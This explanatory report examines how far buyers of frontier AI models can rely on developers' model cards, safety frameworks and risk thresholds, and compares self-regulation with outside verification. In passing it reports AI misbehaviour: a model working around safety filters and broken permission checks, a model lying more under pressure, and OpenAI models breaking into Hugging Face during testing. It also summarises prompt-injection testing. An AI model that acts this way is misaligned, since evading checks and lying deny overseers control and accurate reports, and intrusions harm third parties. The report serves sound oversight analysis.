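# Self-regulation and external oversight of frontier AI developers: how far buyers can rely on model cards

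## What frontier AI developers disclose and who checks it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes its own account of the model's safety, covering what its staff tested, what they found and which safeguards they added. The company largely decides what to test and what to publish. Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people encounter these models through a bank, a social media platform or a news organization that uses them.

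The bank in that chain is a buyer, meaning a company or public body that pays for or adopts a model and builds it into its own work or products. Buyers mostly rely on what the supplier tells them. In 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, surveyed firms about their AI systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provide just over half of the systems that matter most. Only 24% of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own safety assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网财经, 2026), a Chinese news article summarizing the Financial Times' report on the survey. The percentages are rough because only about 100 firms responded and they were reporting on themselves. Also, not every outside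 supplier is a frontier developer. Still, a supervised bank has more staff and more legal reason to look into its suppliers than most buyers do.

### What a buyer can read

Suppose such a bank wants a model to draft replies to customers' complaints. It would probably start with the model card (some developers call it a system card), which is the developer's own published report on the model's abilities, tests, limits and safeguards. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the hospital accreditor Joint Commission and the health AI coalition CHAI, recommends model cards to American hospitals as a way to collect what a vendor knows about a tool's risks, biases and limitations. But that card would describe the vendor's finished tool, and the frontier model underneath may have a separate card that the hospital never reads.

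The bank can also read the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A framework applies to the company's models in general. It sets risk thresholds in advance, which are levels of capability or expected harm at which the developer says it will add safeguards, delay release or stop. *California SB 53* (2025), which requires large developers to publish such frameworks, covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A framework may therefore contain nothing about ordinary errors, such as how often the model misquotes an interest rate.

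There may also be test results from outside evaluators. An outside evaluator is a person or body not employed by the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's evidence. OpenAI says it invites three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its testing methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their own fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observed that when such work draws on non-public information, the developer has considerable control over its timing, its scope and whether it is published.

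The last type of disclosure is the incident report, a notice to an authority, the public or affected parties that an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. The bank may find very little information about incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the report is exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary, but it will be anonymized and aggregated, so the bank could not use it to look up a particular model.

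### Disclosure, verification and enforcement

Suppose a developer reports in its model card that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud. Publishing that number is disclosure. Verification means that someone outside the company reruns the test or inspects the records of the original one. Enforcement means that a false number or a bad result has consequences, such as a fine, a lost contract, or the model's withdrawal.

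Disclosure, verification and enforcement are easy to confuse. A 200-page model card discloses a great deal, but its claims may not have been verified at all. An evaluator can find and publish a serious fault without having the power to make anyone fix it. The terms used for testing add to the confusion. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a model, a system or the organization that runs it. An audit, as the term is used here, is a check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information.

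*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) sets out a regulator's steps in order: decide whether an activity falls within the law, compel disclosure, assess compliance, and enforce. A regulator cannot begin without knowing that a system exists, so the paper's main concern is models that developers use only internally.

Under self-regulation, the developer sets the standard, tests against it and decides what to publish. There is still some enforcement. *Beyond Training* (2026) attributes it to reputation, contracts and what companies can demand of one another, but argues that a trusted third party is still needed to make the companies' attestations meaningful. Under external oversight, someone outside the developer sets the standard, checks the claim or can impose a consequence. Any one of these is enough, so many mixed forms are possible.

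The mildest form of outside checking is testing by invitation, in which the developer controls access. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding this kind of work, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. An industry-run standards body would go a step further. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed news that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before deployment. The discussions were inspired by an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had in mind something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority,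 through which American brokers police one another.

California requires frontier AI developers to disclose information and provides for some outside checking. This approach is known as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a state working group wrote before the legislature passed SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. The verification requirements are weaker than the disclosure requirements. Developers must summarize how far outside evaluators took part, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that the law does not itself require any third-party evaluation. The advocacy group ARI predicted in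 *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without such a requirement, the state would end up enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases.

The European Union has all three powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still partly define the terms on which the office judges them, including what "safe" means and when testing has gone on long enough. Even full access may therefore not make the office's assessment independent of the developer.

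### The argument against relying on voluntary disclosure

The case for wanting more than the developer's own account runs as follows.

1. The developer knows more about the model than the buyer does.
2. The developer gains from a favourable account.
3. The buyer cannot check the account.
4. A false or partial account costs the developer little.
5. Therefore the account alone cannot carry the buyer's decision.

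Few people dispute that developers know more about their models than buyers do. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives exact test conditions or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full description of a model's safeguards would help people who want to break them, but buyers still lack the withheld details, whatever the reason for withholding them.

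A developer competes on speed and market position, and it also decides whether its own system is too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. These pressures give the developer a motive to slant a model card, but they are not evidence that any given card is slanted. A company that hopes to sell to banks for decades also has a motive to keep its disclosures credible.

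Buyers can check some things themselves. A bank, for example, can run a thousand old complaints through the model and count the bad replies. The Joint Commission and CHAI urge hospitals to do this sort of local testing because AI tools may not undergo consistent external review. But the bank cannot find out how well the developer guards the model against theft, or how the model behaved in tests left out of the model card. Tang (2026) adds in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders cannot even confirm that the system tested is the one in use, or that the test record is complete. Model cards are also hard to compare. Developers often test different things, and when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* when they tried to make the comparison simple.

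An American bank would get little help from its supervisors on this. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announces joint guidance from three federal banking agencies, covers the validation of vendors' products but excludes generative and agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards. The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of these kinds of AI.

The premise about cost is the most debatable. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Many of the law's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even for the smallest of these, one maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer caught lying could also lose customers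 worth far more, and might face claims under other laws. But the expected cost of a false account depends on the chance of exposure, which is small where nobody outside the company can check. A partial account is safer still for the company, because an omission may break no rule.

For claims that a buyer cannot test, the developer's account is not enough by itself, though it may still be accurate and useful. A bank that wants help summarizing internal memos might reasonably go ahead on the basis of a model card and a two-week trial. Relying on the developer's word is riskier when the model affects customers' money or a patient's treatment.

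Careful developers also lose out if buyers cannot tell a well-founded safety claim from an unfounded one, because they earn nothing extra for the money they spent supporting theirs. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in AI markets without credible outside checks.

### Three proposed remedies and an objection

Outside testing can help buyers who are unable to check a developer's claims themselves. An evaluator with access to non-public material can examine what buyers cannot, and one good test can serve them all. The difficulty is getting access. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had days to study a model before release where they used to have weeks, and researchers often shared a single connection with strict limits on use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves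 the developer to decide when they are appropriate. Stanford HAI, a university institute, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers and that company policies often discouraged them.

If a developer publishes its risk thresholds before release and then reports how the model measured against them, readers can notice if the company later changes those thresholds. The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which gives developers letter grades, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Publishing the commitments made these changes visible but did not prevent them.

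Incident reporting raises the chance that an overly reassuring model card will be exposed, because a real failure can publicly contradict it. Such failures can happen before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. How much incident reports help a buyer depends on who can read them and how soon.

The usual objection is that safety is too technical, and depends too much on how a customer uses the model, to be summed up in a grade. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, told Axios that business customers decide how to adapt its models and which controls to build in, because the models are open-weight (anyone can download the trained parameters and run them). If so, a single grade for the developer would be a poor guide to any one installation. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026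 AI Safety Index*, the grades average experts' judgments, and a strong score for disclosure does not show how a model will behave. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, judged the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

This objection is good against grades but much weaker against checking companies' claims, which the institute lists among the things independent evaluations can do. If outsiders with special access cannot certify a model as safe, the developer's summary of its own tests is unlikely to do so either. A bank needs someone competent to examine the technical evidence and state plainly what they checked and what they took on trust. It does not need to follow that evidence itself, just as it does not re-audit the books of every firm it lends to.

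For any particular case, such as a law, a letter grade or a break-in, a buyer can ask four questions: what the developer said, what an outsider could see, what happened next, and what a buyer could have done with the information. A finding may not help a buyer even if it is accurate and public and the developer has acted on it. It might reach a bank a month after the contract is signed, or concern biological weapons when the bank was worried about complaints.

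## What model cards report and leave out

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that anyone who releases a machine learning model should publish a short document with it. The card would explain what the model was for, how its makers had tested it, and how well it worked for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type. The paper includes two sample cards, for models that detect smiling faces and toxic comments. Each model did one narrow job, so a reader could check whether the test matched the job.

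Frontier models have no single use, so their model cards have grown longer. The card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 had six pages of assessments and benchmarks, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers. Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted cards to stop people from using models in unsuitable settings, but much of a 2026 card is about whether the developer thinks the model is safe to release.

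### A model card from September 2026

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos has looser restrictions in areas such as biology and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic has since upgraded both, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the newer card follows much the same order, judging by the contents of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

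In the September card's three-page introduction, Anthropic describes the training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, but does not name the datasets. It also states that its own staff ran most of the tests.

The next 30 or so pages cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which puts it at CB-1, the lower of two levels. The company thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It also rates the risk from automated AI research as low, and reports that outside testing by METR was consistent with that.

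In the 14 pages on cybersecurity, Anthropic reports that the model has the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released. It also warns that its filters will block some harmless requests, which a bank's security team would want to know before buying. The next 18 pages, on safeguards and harmlessness, cover harmful requests, child safety, mental health and political bias. The results were mixed, and the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

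The 13-page section on agentic safety covers what can go wrong when the model operates software by itself. It includes tests of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A bank that feeds customers' letters to a model is exposed to this attack. Anthropic reports that, on one external benchmark, the model resisted such attacks better than any of its earlier models.

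The alignment assessment is the longest section, at almost 50 pages, and examines whether the model deceives people, cheats or evades controls. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of the model, it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The company also found the model less honest under pressure than recent versions. It was more likely to lie when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low.

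The model card has 27 pages on the model's own welfare, followed by 40 on capabilities, mostly benchmark scores. In the capabilities section, a hospital would find about two pages on healthcare, and a bank would find five on professional work but no heading for banking or customer complaints. Anthropic tested Mythos for some results and Fable for others, so the bank, which would be buying Fable, would also have to check which version each result describes.

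Anthropic disclosed a lot in this card that reflects badly on it, so model cards are not simply advertising. But readers need more than candour to judge a test result, as the sections on chemical and biological weapons show.

### Three reports compared with a standard

In August 2025 researchers published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can judge the tests' quality. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped to write the standard, applied it to three earlier reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*: OpenAI's on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so reports across the industry were probably worse.

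The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test bears on, what result would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
- **Test construction:** how many questions there were, of what type, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how the testers tried to bring out the ability.
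- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, the uncertainty around them, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or some other point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

Some criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. For instance, a report needs to describe human graders only if humans did the grading.

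Reed and colleagues marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A partial mark required everything on a list of minimum details, and a full mark required all or most of a longer list. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored separately, and then all three met to resolve any differences. They allowed a company to withhold a detail for security reasons if a third party had vouched for it. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. They acknowledge that the scores still involve some judgment.

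OpenAI's o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The best-documented test in the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues then took the best mark any report earned on each criterion. On that basis, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partially met, eight of them fully. So the companies could have improved their reports a good deal just by copying one another.

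One example from each report shows how much a missing detail can matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models, which showed that the new one was somewhat better but gave no idea whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model turned out to beat them on three of the six tests and to be plausibly level on the other three. (The comparison is imperfect, since the experts had taken a harder version of one test.)

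OpenAI's model card reported results from an easier format of a virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which would suggest no progress to someone who read only the card. But when the test's makers at SecureBio later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommended format, which was published only after the card.

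Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers cannot tell what a score means, because the questions might have tested facts that anyone can find in a library or planning that takes years of training.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. Three of these omissions make it especially hard to judge a result, and one of them is the lack of a sample question. A developer can remove a pathogen's name from a question and still give readers a sense of how hard the test was, and publishing a single question does little to compromise a private test.

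Another omission is a full account of elicitation, meaning how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Suppose a model scores 30% when testers ask each question once, and 60% when they let it search the literature and try ten times. A developer that reports only the 30% has told the truth, but someone planning an attack would not stop at one try. The missing detail matters most when a score is reassuringly low, because the model may be weak or the testers may not have tried very hard.

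The reports also did not clearly explain what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests but did not explain what combination of results would have indicated a higher level of risk. Without that, a reader cannot tell whether the tests could ever have gone against the company. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card reports a test of running online influence campaigns in which a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Those are reasonable grounds, and Anthropic disclosed the score, but the decision would be easier to trust if the company had published its rule for discounting a test before running it.

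Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, one type of test and one area of risk. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. They suggest that developers let an independent third party review details that are too sensitive or valuable to publish. The third party could then confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice.

### How complete cards are across the industry

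The broadest comparison of companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The index covers company policies and training data as well as model cards. It describes the flagship models of mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

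The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The individual counts are more informative than this decline, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine had stayed the same, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter.

| What the company disclosed | Companies (out of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 2 |
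| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning those tests | 1 |
| Outside parties it contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results on how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |

A model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test measures. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test questions.

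IBM scored 95 on the transparency index, the highest score in its history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or their efforts to reduce them. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all had mid-range scores. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

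The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into responding. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six. When companies responded to their first scores with corrections and clarifications, the scores rose by almost ten points on average. A low score can therefore mean that a company did not bother to answer, though a buyer would still lack the information.

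Studies of Hugging Face, where thousands of developers post models, show a similar pattern beyond frontier developers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards there and found that more than 90% described the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 machine-generated inventories of what goes into a model. The parts drawn from model cards were the least complete, and information on intended use and safety risks was often missing.

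*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a model's download count did not predict how complete its card was, and that the card's content depended mainly on who had made the model. Many safety sections contained a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, but did not explain how it had been tested or when its safeguards failed. Many cards also left out which other models had been used in training, so a company that builds on such a model cannot tell where the model's safety behaviour came from.

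All these studies measure whether information is present, so a developer could score well by filling in every heading, even if the test itself was poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers might pass off a high completeness score as proof of good testing, and calls this "safetywashing".

### Late, missing and corrected cards

Some models reach buyers without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first card about three weeks later. It told the news site TechCrunch that it had not published one at launch because the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card and told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both explanations depend on a label each company chose itself. OpenAI was selling GPT-4.1 to software developers, who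 would have had the same questions about it whatever OpenAI called it.

Model cards are scarcer for image and video generators. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) searched the public documents for 14 widely used generators for anything on child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public model card. Among the systems with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety. These companies may have safeguards they do not describe, but a buyer has no way of knowing.

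Companies also turn down requests for more information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the developers contacted for the index agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The paper lists some of the reasons companies gave, without naming the companies. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this sort of transparency was unsuitable for a business that sells to enterprises, and a third said it was too busy.

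A card can also change after publication. Two days after releasing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several charts that used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It listed the corrections at the front of the new version, which is good practice, but a bank that had saved the original would still have some results under the wrong name.

### Why competition does not force full disclosure

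Competition might push developers to disclose what their model cards leave out. If buyers care about safety, the safest developer should want to prove it, and its rivals should then have to follow. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, usually called unravelling, in 1981.

Suppose three sellers offer products of quality 90, 60 and 30. Each seller knows its own product's quality. Buyers know only that the three types are equally common, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. They can check any claim for free.

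1. If everyone stays silent, buyers expect the average and pay 60.
2. The seller of 90 can do better by proving its quality, so it discloses and gets 90.
3. Buyers now know that a silent seller has either 60 or 30, so they pay 45 for silence.
4. The seller of 60 does better by disclosing too, and gets 60.
5. Only the seller of 30 is left. Its silence gives it away, so it gains nothing by hiding.

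Nearly every seller discloses, even without a law requiring it. Now suppose that buyers cannot check the claims and sellers can lie without penalty. All three sellers can claim 90. Buyers then learn nothing from the claim, so they go back to paying 60. The best seller gets 30 less than its product is worth, and the worst gets 30 more. If high quality is expensive to produce, the best seller may stop producing it, as happens under adverse selection.

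Unravelling can also stall when proof is possible but expensive. Suppose a seller must pay 20 to prove its quality. The seller of 90 still discloses, because it gets 70 instead of 60. Once that seller has disclosed, the seller of 60 would get 40 by proving its quality and 45 by keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet, and buyers cannot tell it from the seller of 30.

AI developers often cannot prove their claims, and disclosure can be expensive for them. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, while published risks can help an injured customer sue. This fits their finding that 12 companies published capability tests at release and only four published risk tests. Only two companies gave outsiders the means to rerun the capability tests, so most capability claims are harder to check than they look.

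Buyers also have trouble treating an omission from a model card as a sign of poor safety, because a developer may have other reasons for it. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and some may regard their computing resources as a trade secret. Careful and careless developers can give the same explanation for the same omission. Safety also can't be reduced to a single score. One model may be better at resisting hidden instructions but worse at telling the truth, so buyers with different needs will disagree about which seller is best.

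There is some evidence that demanding customers lead developers to disclose more. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which probably ask more questions than consumers do. All three wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise the score, but Google, Meta and OpenAI did the same and scored much lower. Business customers have not asked enough to bring the largest developers up to the same level.

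### Reporting who ran the tests

When an outsider has checked a claim, the buyer needs to know who checked it and what they could see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include this information, either in a separate document or in the model card.

An audit card would record who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. The evaluators would also justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. If a tester had three days and could use only the public version of a model, the audit card would show that.

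Staufer and colleagues checked how much of this was already standard by scoring 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. They gave 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal amount and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on how evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, had any information on selection or pay. The reports by outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute, had none.

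These scores measure what the reports contain, not how well the testing was done. They also come from an earlier period, and some evaluators may disclose more now. But they show that naming an outside evaluator in a model card does not establish that the evaluation was independent. A bank that reads "external testing was consistent with our assessment" should still ask who paid for the testing and who decided what to publish.

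### Which claims a buyer can check

The bank from the earlier example, which wants a model to draft replies to complaints, can check some of a model card's claims fairly cheaply but has no way to check others.

| Claim in the card | Can the bank check it? |
|---|---|
| The model does well on professional tasks | Yes, by trying it on the bank's own work |
| It rarely refuses harmless requests | Yes, by counting refusals in a trial |
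| It reached a given benchmark score | Sometimes, if the developer published the code and prompts |
| It resists hidden instructions | Partly, by attacking its own installation |
| It rarely works around its controls | No, because the developer holds the monitoring records |
| It cannot help to develop a new biological weapon | No, because the bank lacks the experts, the test questions and the version without safeguards |
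| The training data came from lawful and suitable sources | No, unless the developer names them |

Trials have limits even for claims in the first group. If the bank runs 1,000 old complaints through the model and finds no serious errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 0.3%, provided that the old complaints resemble the new ones. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials. To show with the same confidence that a fault occurs in fewer than 0.01% of cases, the bank would need about 30,000 trials with no failures.

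Anthropic reported that rate for the September model's workarounds. A large bank could afford 30,000 trials, but they would not confirm the figure, because it describes how the model behaved inside Anthropic, on Anthropic's own tasks and permissions. Someone would have to examine the company's records to check it.

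## Risk thresholds before release in California and the European Union

A model card describes what a developer found, but to judge the decision to release a model, a buyer also needs to know which findings would have prevented the release. Developers set these risk thresholds in advance, in their safety frameworks. California and the European Union now expect the largest developers to set thresholds, although both mostly let the developer choose them.

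### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a threshold for cybersecurity, which the company applied in August 2026 to a new model called Astra. It has five parts:

1. The harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. The measurable sign. OpenAI can't wait for an attack on that scale, so it looks for an ability that would make one more likely, such as finding unknown software flaws and exploiting them.
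3. The test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws. It also had experts try the model on a well-protected browser and operating system.
4. The level. A model is "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep cyberattacks small. It is "Critical" if it can attack many well-protected systems without human help.
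5. The action. A High model needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what they are.

A developer can keep to its threshold and still miss a harm if it watches for the wrong ability or uses a test that is too easy. The fourth step also leaves room for judgment. At OpenAI, an internal committee weighs the test scores and other evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

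On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the work on the model that did not meet new security controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. By 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical, restarted the large run and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

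The threshold had some effect. OpenAI reported high costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But the threshold was not the only cause of these changes, because the two-week pause came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that did not involve Astra.

The weaker point is that OpenAI itself decided what counted as safe enough. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising an update. It worked out the safeguards for a Critical model when it already had a model that was probably at that level, and it declared them sufficient 25 days after the first announcement.

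Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for an earlier model. There are other safeguards in addition to refusals, so not all of the remaining 8.5% would have succeeded. Still, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives no figure for how much protection is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. The framework's highest cybersecurity level is also Critical, so later models could become much better at hacking without crossing another threshold.

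OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The checks could therefore affect even a bank that only wants a model to draft replies to complaints. In ChatGPT, a person may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops in software that calls the model directly, which is how a bank would probably use it. OpenAI published the warning before the launch, so a bank could have arranged for staff to pick up the stopped tasks.

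### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most thresholds in these frameworks describe what a model can do. A threshold could instead limit the probability and size of harm, as safety rules do in some other industries. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours.

The wording of a threshold can also be qualitative or quantitative. The examples below come from OpenAI's framework and from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

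| Developer | Threshold or definition | What it measures | Number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new biological or chemical weapons require | Capability | No |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats | Capability | No |
| Anthropic | AI research automation plausibly helps to double the rate of AI progress | Capability, judged by its effect | Yes |
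| OpenAI | The model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Capability, judged by its effect | Yes |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured | Size of harm | Yes |

OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies the size of the harm but not the maximum acceptable probability of it, which a full risk threshold would include.

Developers avoid risk thresholds because risk is hard to estimate, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The model then adds 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 expected attacks a year, or one every 25 years. But nobody knows the number of groups very well. If it is two, the model adds one attack every 250 years, and if it is 200, one every two and a half years. A capability threshold avoids this problem because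 it depends only on what the model can do, which the developer can test. However, it doesn't show how much risk the developer has accepted.

Thresholds stated as numbers can be ambiguous too. In February 2026 Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research as the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are quite different. Anthropic chose the first and gave an example. If the resources that go into AI normally grow by the equivalent of ninefold in a year, two years' progress in one year means growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. In July it revised the threshold again to specify that a model has not crossed it if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress level. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had been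 hard to apply.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team, while the May version requires a model to replace the rare specialists. A model that helped a great deal without replacing anyone could therefore meet the February threshold but not the May one. The May version is broader in another respect, because it covers catastrophes about as bad as COVID-19, while the February version covered only far worse ones. Anthropic used the May wording, then less than four months old, when it judged in September that Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of the threshold. A buyer who compares model cards from February and September should check whether the thresholds stayed the same.

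### The retreat from pledges to pause

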